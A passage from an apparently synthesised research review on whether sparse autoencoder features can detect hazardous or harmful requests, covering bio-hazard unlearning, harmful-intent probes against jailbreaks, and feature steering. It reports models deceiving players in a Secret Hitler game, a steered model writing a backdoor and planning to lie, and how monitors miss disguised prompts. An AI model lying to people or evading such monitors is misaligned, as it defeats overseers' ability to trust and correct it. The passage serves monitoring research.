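DeLeeuw acknowledges the study's weaknesses. The study selected features with a statistical test but did not check that they meant what their group names implied, and many turned out to represent general technical and governance vocabulary. DeLeeuw fitted the matrix $\mathbf{T}$ to the same 75 prompts that it then scored, and fitting it to prompts with different framings reversed the order of the grades. DeLeeuw also wrote the original prompts to be suitable for a university lecture, and one illustrative "hazard-adjacent"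 example is a scene from a pandemic thriller, which most policies would allow. The study is weak evidence that no hazard feature exists, but it shows how easily a group of biology features can be mistaken for one.

### Removing hazardous biology

Experiments on machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, also test this separation. If the same features represent hazardous and harmless biology, suppressing them should damage the model's knowledge of both. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports this reasoning by varying how much structure the two kinds of knowledge share inside a model.

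Most of these experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) worked on the biology questions with two small Gemma models. Whenever a selected feature fired, they set it to a fixed negative value, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction to the feature's decoder column. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect.

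Their main example was a feature that fires on evolution, natural selection and mutation. One WMDP question is about what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. With the feature set to about −20, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one with more than 99% confidence, while its answers on unrelated subjects stayed as good as before. But natural selection is a school subject, so the model "unlearned" a question from a hazard test through a feature that doesn't represent any hazard.

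To remove more of the knowledge that the WMDP test measures, Farrell and colleagues chose 10 to 50 features that were common in text related to biological weapons and rare in Wikipedia articles. Intervening on these features lowered WMDP scores about as much as RMU, an established method that retrains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations. However, it damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did.

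Those subjects were US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. A method that removed everything the model knew about biology could pass this test with almost no measured damage. Karvonen and colleagues used the same design in the unlearning part of their benchmark, which selects features by comparison with Wikipedia text and measures damage on subjects unrelated to biology. A good score there shows that a dictionary has features specific to biology, but doesn't show that it separates hazardous biology from the rest.

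The same problem affects a later and more successful method. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) intervene only if the selected features fire on a large enough share of a prompt's tokens. They set the threshold so that about 5% of Wikipedia passages exceed it. On biology questions that the original model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method. Accuracy on history, geography, computer science and ageing stayed above 99%.

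Muhamed and colleagues then tried a version that used no hazardous text. They searched a public catalogue of feature descriptions for "Biology" and suppressed the top 20 features. This also beat RMU and the earlier SAE method. The result supports their claim that readable features are useful, but it also confirms that a dictionary can do well on this test using features that detect biology in general.

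### Damage to harmless biology

A better test selects features by comparing hazardous biology with ordinary biology. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al., 2025) did this by discarding every feature that fired on more than about one in 10,000 tokens of safe biology text. Its strongest intervention reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing. Accuracy on a mixed set of harmless questions also fell, from 57.1% to 53.5%, whereas RMU left it intact. Intervening on features that rarely fire on safe biology text can therefore still reduce accuracy on other harmless questions.

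The strongest evidence of separation comes from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, who measured damage on harmless biology itself. They collected research abstracts on expert-level virology as the target and abstracts on general biology as the material to keep. From the features that fired more often on the target, they kept those with a high ratio

$$\rho_i = \frac{A_i(\text{virology})}{A_i(\text{general biology}) + \epsilon},$$

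where $A_i$ is the feature's total activation over a set of abstracts and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then retrained the language model so that these features stayed quiet on virology, while its activations on general biology changed as little as possible.

The table compares the results with those of RMU and ELM, another method that retrains the model without using an SAE.

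| Language model | Method | Hazardous biology, correct | School and college biology, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% |

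On Llama, CRISP removed about 86% of the model's advantage over guessing on the hazardous questions and only about 5% of its advantage on school and college biology. RMU removed 78% and 17%, respectively. All three methods include some protection for harmless text, so the features probably account for part of the difference.

This is a real separation within biology, but it is between expert virology and general biology, so a virologist's legitimate question would be grouped with harmful ones. The writing tests suggest some damage to topics closer to that boundary. Ashuach and colleagues had the models write about topics such as genetics and infection and scored their fluency from 0 to 2. Llama's score fell from 1.24 to 0.77 and Gemma's from 1.07 to 0.92, although RMU did more damage to both models.

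Most of the features that CRISP selected had descriptions related to viruses, disease transmission or biological threats. The catalogue described the two exceptions on Gemma as features for flowers and for financial crises, but the first also fired on viral replication and the second on poisoning and terrorism. A person choosing features by their descriptions would have missed both, and suppressing them presumably affects some text about flowers and finance.

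A test without SAEs suggests that language models represent a finer distinction. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, pairs hazardous queries with benign ones from the same field. The method finds the main directions that the benign queries occupy in a layer and lets weight changes act only on the remaining directions. If the hazardous queries lay entirely within the benign directions, these changes could not affect them.

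Qwen3.5-4B went from answering 22.5% of hazardous queries to answering 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the matched benign ones. For Gemma 3 4B, the share fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. At least in the Qwen model, the activations seem to separate closely matched requests, so a dictionary could in principle have features for the difference.

Dictionaries may have shown so little of this partly because of the choice of layer. Ronchetti argues that paired queries look alike in the first half of a model and diverge mainly in deeper layers. Muhamed and colleagues used dictionaries for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, as did Farrell and colleagues in their main comparison. Features from such an early layer probably reflect a query's vocabulary more than its purpose.

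### Proteins, genomes and molecules

Some researchers have trained SAEs on models of biological and chemical structures instead of text. These experiments avoid the problem of intent, because the label describes the protein or molecule itself.

In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) studied two models that design proteins or predict their shapes. They compared 275 proteins linked to disease or poisoning with 275 benign ones of similar length. They kept proteins related to those in the training data out of the test data, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising protein families. At one depth in the design model, a classifier trained on features had an AUROC of 0.817, against 0.763 for one trained on raw activations. At the other depths, and throughout the second model, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse on these proteins. The scores varied by about 0.1 between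 test groups, so even the best result is uncertain.

The best single feature at that depth had an AUROC of 0.819, about the same as the whole classifier. But Yu and Olson chose it from 12,288 candidates using the same proteins they scored it on, so the figure is probably a little high. The benign proteins also came from a database search that excluded anything labelled as a toxin or virulence factor, so they did not include close relatives of the hazardous ones, such as medically useful variants of toxins.

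*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes features that are more active in genomic regions of concern, but calls them "descriptive candidate associations" because the same data was used both to select and to display them.

*Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) trained an SAE on a model that represents molecules. One feature detected nitrate groups perfectly, although only about one molecule in 1,000 contains one. The best single number in the model's raw activations was almost useless for this. Features and raw activations predicted toxicity about equally well, scoring 0.606 and 0.603 where 1 is perfect, but the feature classifier needed only 19 significant inputs, compared with 213 for the raw activations.

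So the dictionary made the information about toxicity more compact without adding to it. That information can't always separate a harmful request from a legitimate one, because both can concern the same toxic molecule.

### Bleach and ammonia

The closest thing to a test on chemistry requests is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to refuse. The model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because mixing them produces a toxic gas, although it will advertise either one alone. This resembles a real policy distinction because each word is harmless and the danger comes from the combination.

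The researchers traced the refusal with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features reproduce the computations of a model's layers instead of its activations at one point. Features for the danger of mixing cleaning chemicals contributed to more general features for harmful requests, which led to the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern for other dangers. Features for specific harms respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond mainly when a user asks for something harmful.

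These general features come closer to a policy distinction than the biology features above, since they seem to respond to the request as well as its subject. But they may be missing from many dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on the kind of text used for a model's initial training, without conversations. They suspect that a model first learns about many separate harms and then connects them to a general "harmful request" feature when developers train it to refuse.

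However, this is a single prompt, with no harmless counterpart that mentions both chemicals. A question about why bleach and ammonia should never be mixed would presumably activate the features for the danger too, and a model should answer it. It matters more whether the general harmful-request features would stay inactive, and the advertisement alone can't show that. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes.

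No published experiment appears to test dictionary features on matched pairs of harmful and legitimate chemistry requests, such as the overview of methamphetamine and the recipe. Dictionaries do have features for common chemical elements, but those identify topics. The unlearning studies described here left out WMDP's chemistry questions. Farrell and colleagues explain that their small models did worse on these questions than on the biology ones, which makes it harder to tell whether an intervention has removed anything. Open models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this is probably less of a problem now.

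## Harmful intent and harmless look-alikes: features compared with linear probes

Tests of general harmful intent come closer to a policy distinction than the biology experiments do, because some include harmless prompts that contain the text of a harmful request. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used such prompts to compare SAE features with linear probes. The probes did better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected features to do better, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

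### Google DeepMind's test

The classifiers had to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. A prompt still counted as harmful if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing, so detecting refusals would not have been enough.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests, including one that tells the model to act out the request as a character in a coming-of-age show. They also made hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that look harmful, by keeping the text of a harmful request and changing what the model has to do with it. Some ask how many words the text contains. Others put the request in a numbered list of harmless instructions and tell the model to ignore that item.

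The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used different sources, including AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests) and prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake. The harmful requests came with two new jailbreaks, and the new hard negatives asked the model to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. A classifier that had only learned to recognise word-counting questions would therefore fail on them. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

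Smith and colleagues read the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on these activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

Single features from Gemma Scope did much worse than the linear probe and couldn't fit the training data. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data helped a great deal. The best single feature then came close to the probe in some out-of-distribution tests but still scored below it.

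The researchers also tried k-sparse probes with 2 to 50 features. With five or more features, the probes came close to the linear probe on familiar data, and with about 20 they could fit the training set, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution data. Results were similar whether the researchers chose features by their average difference between the classes or by a regression that penalises extra features. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

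Finally, they trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions. The table gives the loss in performance compared with a probe on the original activations.

| Dictionary | Training data | Validation data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 lowers the out-of-distribution AUROC to about 0.95. The probe on the original activations ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 pairs, compared with about 1 in 20 for the probe on the reconstruction. This drop barely showed in the validation data, so a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would conclude that the dictionary had kept everything relevant.

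No single feature matched the probe, so by the strictest standard these dictionaries did not resolve harmful intent. A small set of features resolved it on familiar prompts, but less reliably when harmful requests were disguised in new ways. The reconstruction preserved most of the distinction but lost some of it on out-of-distribution data, which matters most for monitoring because users keep inventing new jailbreaks.

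### How hard the look-alikes were

The probe's score of 0.999 doesn't mean it could enforce a safety policy almost perfectly. The team's own hard negatives are harmless because they ask for an operation on a text, such as repeating it in capitals, but a policy often has to separate two sincere questions about the same subject, like the overview of methamphetamine and the recipe. The harmful and harmless prompts also came largely from different collections, which may differ in ways the researchers didn't notice.

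Linear probes look less impressive in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes for four language models on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier scored 0.728, so the activations carried a good deal of information beyond the wording.

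The same probes did worse on OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. When Tsatsos instead used a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

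Several differences could explain why Google DeepMind's probe did so much better. It was trained on about nine times as many examples, including disguised ones, and it used activations from a chat model, while Tsatsos used models that had not had chat training. The harmful prompts in AdvBench may also be easier to tell from harmless ones than the toxic prompts in OR-Bench are.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) suggests that probes for malicious prompts often rely on wording. It finds that they learn instructional phrasing and trigger words and do poorly once researchers control for these patterns, so linear probes can fail on look-alikes too. Tsatsos didn't test SAE features, which leaves open whether they would do better or worse than probes on these harder prompts.

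### Why the features transferred poorly

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for their result and suspect that more than one is correct.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The researchers had assumed that a classifier could detect it by combining features for concepts such as danger, violence and signs of a jailbreak. If it depends on many more concepts, a classifier would need many features to capture it, even with a perfect dictionary.

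The linear probe's success doesn't rule this out, because one direction can combine a large number of features. Suppose that a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ reads the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. By the decoder formula, its score (leaving out the probe's own bias) is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\right).$$

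Every feature adds its strength times a fixed weight to the score, and a $k$-sparse probe can use only $k$ of these terms. If the important weights are spread over hundreds of features, no small set of features will reproduce the score.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a stable linear direction for harmful intent in 12 models, including some altered to stop them refusing. A hundred labelled examples of each class were enough to find it. But the paper says that finding a direction doesn't isolate a unique computational feature. A language model could therefore contain the information a probe needs without representing harmful intent as a separate concept.

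A second possibility is that the dictionary lacks some of the necessary directions, so the classifier has to approximate them with the features it has. The losses in reconstruction support this. A probe on the reconstruction can use every feature, so a need for many features can't explain why it did worse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the reconstruction might still contain the information in a form that the probe didn't learn to use from its training examples. Fine-tuning on chat data improved the results, as one would expect if the original dictionary was incomplete, but adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

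The dictionary may also have learned the right concepts badly, for instance because absorption left gaps in a feature for harmful requests.

Finally, the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents harm, so a sparse classifier may rely on the wrong features. In an early version of the researchers' data, only Alpaca contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating HarmBench from Alpaca. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests, so at least the patterns they found can't explain the result. The cleaning probably also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the same patterns.

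Work on other classifiers also suggests that accidental patterns are not the main cause. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests malicious-prompt classifiers on datasets held out from training, from a collection of 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts. According to David and Fomin's summary in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on the held-out datasets than on those used in training, but SAE features that served as shortcuts for particular datasets did not cause the drop.

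What a company should do depends on which explanation is right. Better training could fix a dictionary that is incomplete or has learned concepts badly. But if harmful intent depends on hundreds of concepts, better training won't produce a short list of features that a person could check.

### Was the probe bound to win?

One could object that the comparison was unfair to SAEs, because they lose some of the information in the activations and learn without labels.

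Even on the training data, a linear classifier that uses all the features could beat a linear probe on the raw activations, despite the lost information. Features pass through a threshold, which lets the classifier draw boundaries that the probe cannot. The objection that features lose information is more convincing for classifiers limited to a few features. Smith and colleagues accepted it in advance for familiar data, where they did not expect features to beat the probe.

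Losing information can help on unfamiliar data. If the dictionary had kept the concepts relevant to harm and dropped accidental patterns, its features would have transferred better than the raw activations. They did not, so the OOD results are some evidence against these dictionaries. But the researchers became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on OOD data, which makes the results weaker evidence against SAEs in general than they first appeared.

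A subtler objection is that the language model may have its own concept of harm, which only partly matches the benchmark's labels. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly and still lose to a probe trained on the labels. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way to study a model, and a fairer test for that purpose might measure how well features predict the model's behaviour. But the defence doesn't help a company that wants to enforce a policy, because the policy defines what counts as harmful.

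### Results across 113 datasets

The DeepMind test covers one concept in one model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares features with other methods on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. Its main results are for Gemma 2 9B, and it repeats the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

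To avoid crediting SAEs with lucky results, the researchers imagined a practitioner who, for each task, picks whichever of five kinds of classifier on raw activations does best on validation data. They then added classifiers built on 16 or 128 SAE features to the options and checked whether test results improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

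SAEs had no meaningful advantage on average when training data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. The researchers tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets in which one class made up only 5% of the examples, and labels of which up to half were wrong. Dictionary width mattered little, but dictionaries with more active features per token did better. A wider dictionary may therefore be more likely to have a feature for a rare concept without being any more useful for classification.

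On eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On these prompts, the SAE classifiers often performed worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. In a task that required detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French. When the researchers tested the phrase alone in different languages, the feature was most active in English and did not fire on the French version.

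This supports the view that dictionaries can learn a concept badly. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", is correct for English text but doesn't show that the feature misses mentions in other languages. A policy monitor with a similar feature for explosives would miss a request in another language. Bricken and colleagues found that features did better than raw activations on translated and encoded biology prompts, but their classifier could combine many features.

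The researchers also tested whether irrelevant features caused the poor transfer. For three of the changed tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the prompts, so most of the poor transfer came from how the relevant features responded to unfamiliar text.

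Features did better in one case where some labels were wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. But over the whole dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the regression could also reveal the mislabelled sentences.

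### Choosing a feature by its description

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested a more direct way to build a monitor, which is to search a catalogue for a feature whose description matches the concept. They took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so the dictionaries supposedly had a feature for each. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept. The test also included hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For example, a test for a feature about river banks might include a text about a bank that lends money.

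The table shows AUROC averaged over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Difference in means is a simple method that scores a text along the direction from the average negative example to the average positive one.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best SAE feature according to the labelled examples | 0.917 |
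| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 |

A developer with labelled examples could thus find a single feature that did nearly as well as a probe, but choosing a feature by its description would give a much worse detector. The supervised methods needed only 144 examples per concept, so a company with enough labelled examples to choose its features properly also has enough to train a probe.

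Wu and colleagues blame part of the low score on the descriptions, which often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Better descriptions might narrow the gap. The test is also weak evidence about policy distinctions, because word counts did almost as well as the best features despite the hard negatives. Word counts would probably be less useful for telling the overview of methamphetamine from the recipe, because the two share so many words.

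### A result in favour of features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that features outperformed linear probes. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens in a text and set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic regression to these values, using every feature in the dictionary.

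These classifiers generally did better than word counts and a linear probe on the last token. In a comparison on toxic text in several languages, classifiers using the full set of features had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the last-token probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for classifiers limited to a small number of features.

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the conflict with Kantamneni and colleagues' results. The SAE classifier used information from every token, while the probe used only the last one. If a long message began with an insult, the SAE classifier would receive that information directly, but the probe could detect it only if the language model had carried it forward to the last token.

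Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this can matter. When both methods used only the last token, the SAE classifier won on 2.2% of datasets. When it could take each feature's highest value over all tokens and the baseline still saw only the last token, it won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. They then gave the baseline access to the whole text as well, with a probe of the form

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q}}}.$$

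Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation on token $t$. The learned vector $\mathbf{v}$ scores each token, and $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much that token counts. Adding this probe to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that replacing activations with zeros and ones made no significant difference.

The task may matter too. Toxic language often contains offensive words that a classifier can detect anywhere in a text, whereas harmful intent depends on how the parts of a request fit together. The DeepMind researchers think the language model they studied collects information about harm at the end of the user's message. If so, pooling across every token would add little, which may be why Smith and colleagues gained less from it than Bricken and colleagues did.

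Even if the advantage held against a fairer baseline, the result would not show that a small set of features can resolve a policy distinction, because the classifier had at least 16,000 inputs and did best when it used all of them. Gallifant and colleagues tested robustness to changes of language but left other new kinds of text for future work. Classifiers trained on English lost 15% to 20% of their F1 score on other languages.

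### Silent features and distributed concepts

More recent work suggests that some of the missing information may lie in features that do not fire. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, distinguish two reasons a feature might not fire. The prompt may be unrelated to the feature, or it may drive the feature while other active features hold it below its threshold. The feature's ordinary activation is zero in both cases.

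To tell these cases apart, they give feature $f$ two scores on each prompt:

$$\alpha_f = \mathbf{e}_f\cdot\bar{\mathbf{r}}, \qquad \gamma_f = \sum_{s} |w_{s\to f}|\,\bar{a}_s.$$

The first is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the model's average activation over the prompt, which measures how strongly the prompt drives the feature. The second adds up the influence of the active features that suppress the feature, weighting each one's average activation $\bar{a}_s$ by the strength of its negative connection. The researchers call their method counterfactual because it estimates a feature's potential to fire even when the feature does not fire.

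They selected 50 safety features in Gemma 2 2B and trained a linear classifier to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model had refused. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.788 with the counterfactual scores, 0.657 with the same features' raw activations, and 0.668 with all 2,301 features that had fired on the data. So the advantage came from the scores and not from the choice of features.

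This is a promising way to get more out of a dictionary, but it doesn't show that features can match linear probes. The first score is a linear function of the model's activations, so some of the gain may come from recovering information that the features' thresholds removed. Swain and Dutta did not compare their method with a trained linear probe on those activations. Their linear baseline used the difference in means and scored only 0.546, which suggests that it was weak or that their prompts were unusually hard. They also used transcoders, so the result may not carry over to SAEs.

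Another way to test whether a dictionary isolates a safety concept is to change its features and see what else changes. If a few features controlled refusal, changing them should affect refusal while disturbing the model less than moving its activations along a general direction would. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that such an advantage can depend on an unfair comparison. On Gemma 2 9B, changing SAE features at one layer appeared more efficient than a general intervention spread over all layers. When they restricted the general intervention to the same layer, it was more efficient than changing the features, even when they restricted it further to directions that the chosen features could represent.

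SAE interventions kept a large advantage on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but on those models the researchers compared them only with interventions across all layers. On the 9B model, no single feature turned refusal on or off. A group of hundreds of features controlled it, which fits the explanation that safety concepts don't reduce to a few features.

In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues base a new kind of SAE on the same idea. They argue that refusal and harmful compliance depend on structure spread across the activations, and that the usual sparsity penalty captures this poorly because it treats features as independent. Their method encourages the dictionary's directions to reflect which neurons tend to be active together. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with a measure of selective refusal, which rewards refusing harmful requests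 while answering harmless ones. It scored 20.1 points higher than an otherwise identical SAE on one benchmark and 16.8 points higher on another.

These gains suggest that the standard training objective partly caused the poor results, though they come from steering a model's answers, not from classifying prompts. It is also unclear whether the improved directions correspond to concepts a person could name. A dictionary could get better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones by spreading the distinction over more directions, which would make its classifications harder to check.

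## Fiction, discussion and real plans

Safety policies usually allow mentioning a burglary in a newspaper or depicting one in a novel, but forbid helping someone plan one. The hard negatives in Google DeepMind's test don't show whether features make this distinction, because they contained only trivial requests, such as for a word count. A novelist's request may be much closer to a burglar's.

### What activates the safety features of Claude 3 Sonnet

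Templeton and colleagues searched their three dictionaries for features that might matter for safety and published excerpts that activate them strongly. The excerpts show that some of these features relate only loosely to the behaviour a monitor would look for.

| Feature | Excerpts among those that activate it most |
|---|---|
| Biding time and hiding strength | A man who keeps quiet for nearly ten years; people who hide until they can strike |
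| Treacherous turns | A buyer who changes course once a deal closes; a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession |
| Secrecy or discreetness | Black operations; an anonymous gift to a synagogue; secret court orders |
| Biological weapons | Why terrorists might choose such weapons; changes that make a microbe more harmful; anthrax |

No excerpt comes from a conversation in which a user asks an AI model for help, because neither the dictionaries' training text nor the text that the researchers searched for examples contained any. Many of the excerpts look like film or television dialogue. In ordinary text, the people who announce that they are waiting for the perfect moment for revenge are mostly fictional characters. A dictionary therefore probably learns what planning looks like largely from fiction, which makes it harder to find a feature for real plans.

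The paper describes the biological weapons feature in two ways. The main text relates it to producing biological weapons, while the appendix describes it as "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". A policy would treat production and discussion very differently. The excerpts fit the appendix's description better.

Other feature descriptions seem closer to what policies forbid. The appendix lists features for how to make illegal drugs, for the chemical precursors of drugs and explosives, and for people planning terrorist attacks, so the dictionaries divide dangerous subjects quite finely. But text about people planning an attack could come from a court report, a thriller or the planners themselves, and Templeton and colleagues did not test which of these activate the feature.

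"Scaling Monosemanticity" also warns against inferring the model's intentions from its features. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, features for AI that threatens humanity activated, along with one for characters who discover that they are fictional. The model might use the threat features only to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. The same caution applies to users' intentions, since a person who asks how a nerve agent killed its victims may activate the same features as someone who wants to use one.

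### One direction for talking and doing

A feature that fires on discussion of an act can also make the model perform it, so the choice of excerpts doesn't fully explain the overlap between discussion and action. The backdoor feature fires on discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system), and when Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value, the model wrote a working backdoor into its code. When they forced the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, the model planned, in its private notes, to lie to the user.

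A feature that covers both discussion of a danger and real attempts at it helps with recognizing the attempts. By the frequency rule, a concept has to be common in the training text to get its own feature, and ordinary text contains far more discussion of weapons and break-ins than attempts at them. A shared feature can be learned from the discussion even if the attempts are too rare to get their own. Templeton and colleagues hope that a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of a danger will also catch specific instances of it.

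The same property makes the feature a poor indicator of what a user is doing, unless real plans activate it more strongly than discussion does. Templeton and colleagues found that strong activations fit a feature's description better than weak ones. But the examples that most strongly activate the biological weapons feature include general discussion of the threat, so a higher threshold might miss real plans while still flagging discussion.

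In one experiment, they asked the model how to synthesise methamphetamine, the drug from the opening example, and estimated which features contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal. A general harm feature, which is active on texts describing drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, contributed the most. This feature evidently helps the model refuse, but it also responds to descriptions of harm, so something else must help the model treat a question about what the drug does to the body as acceptable.

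### Vulnerable code with a warning attached

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for features that distinguish describing a danger from producing it. It used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. It compared activations while the model generated three kinds of code: code with a security hole, similar code with a warning not to use it, and secure code.

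The most prominent feature, which a public catalogue associates with code execution, reached activations of 150 to 180 on vulnerable code both with and without the warning, but stayed below 20 on secure code. A linear probe trained on the vulnerable code without warnings also recognised, with complete confidence, the vulnerable code that included them. Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents warning about a vulnerability and implementing it as the same thing.

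The measurements don't support such a strong conclusion. The warned-against code was still vulnerable, so a good feature for vulnerable code ought to fire on both. The probe learned to separate vulnerable from secure code, and its success on code with warnings shows only that the warnings did not stop it from detecting the vulnerability. Testing whether the activations also represent the difference in framing would require training a probe on that difference. Such a probe would probably succeed easily, if only because the text with warnings contains the words "DO NOT USE".

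The experiment shows that a monitor using this feature would flag both a security lesson and an insecure program. In another part of the study, Enkhbayar trained a model on indirect references to hacking, including fiction, but left these out of the comparison of features.

### When models lie in a game

A related question is whether features labelled "deception" respond when a model deceives someone or only when a text is about deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which some players must hide their allegiance. Each model received an invented record of play and the role of the Fascist Leader. The other players then demanded to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably lose the model the game, and although the game had a rule against lying, it was not really enforced.

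All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, and the rates varied. Grok 3, for example, lied in two of ten trials.

The researchers then examined Gemma Scope features during the lies. Four features looked like obvious candidates from their automatic descriptions:

- deception and betrayal
- falsehoods in political speech
- deception and manipulation
- misinformation in news contexts

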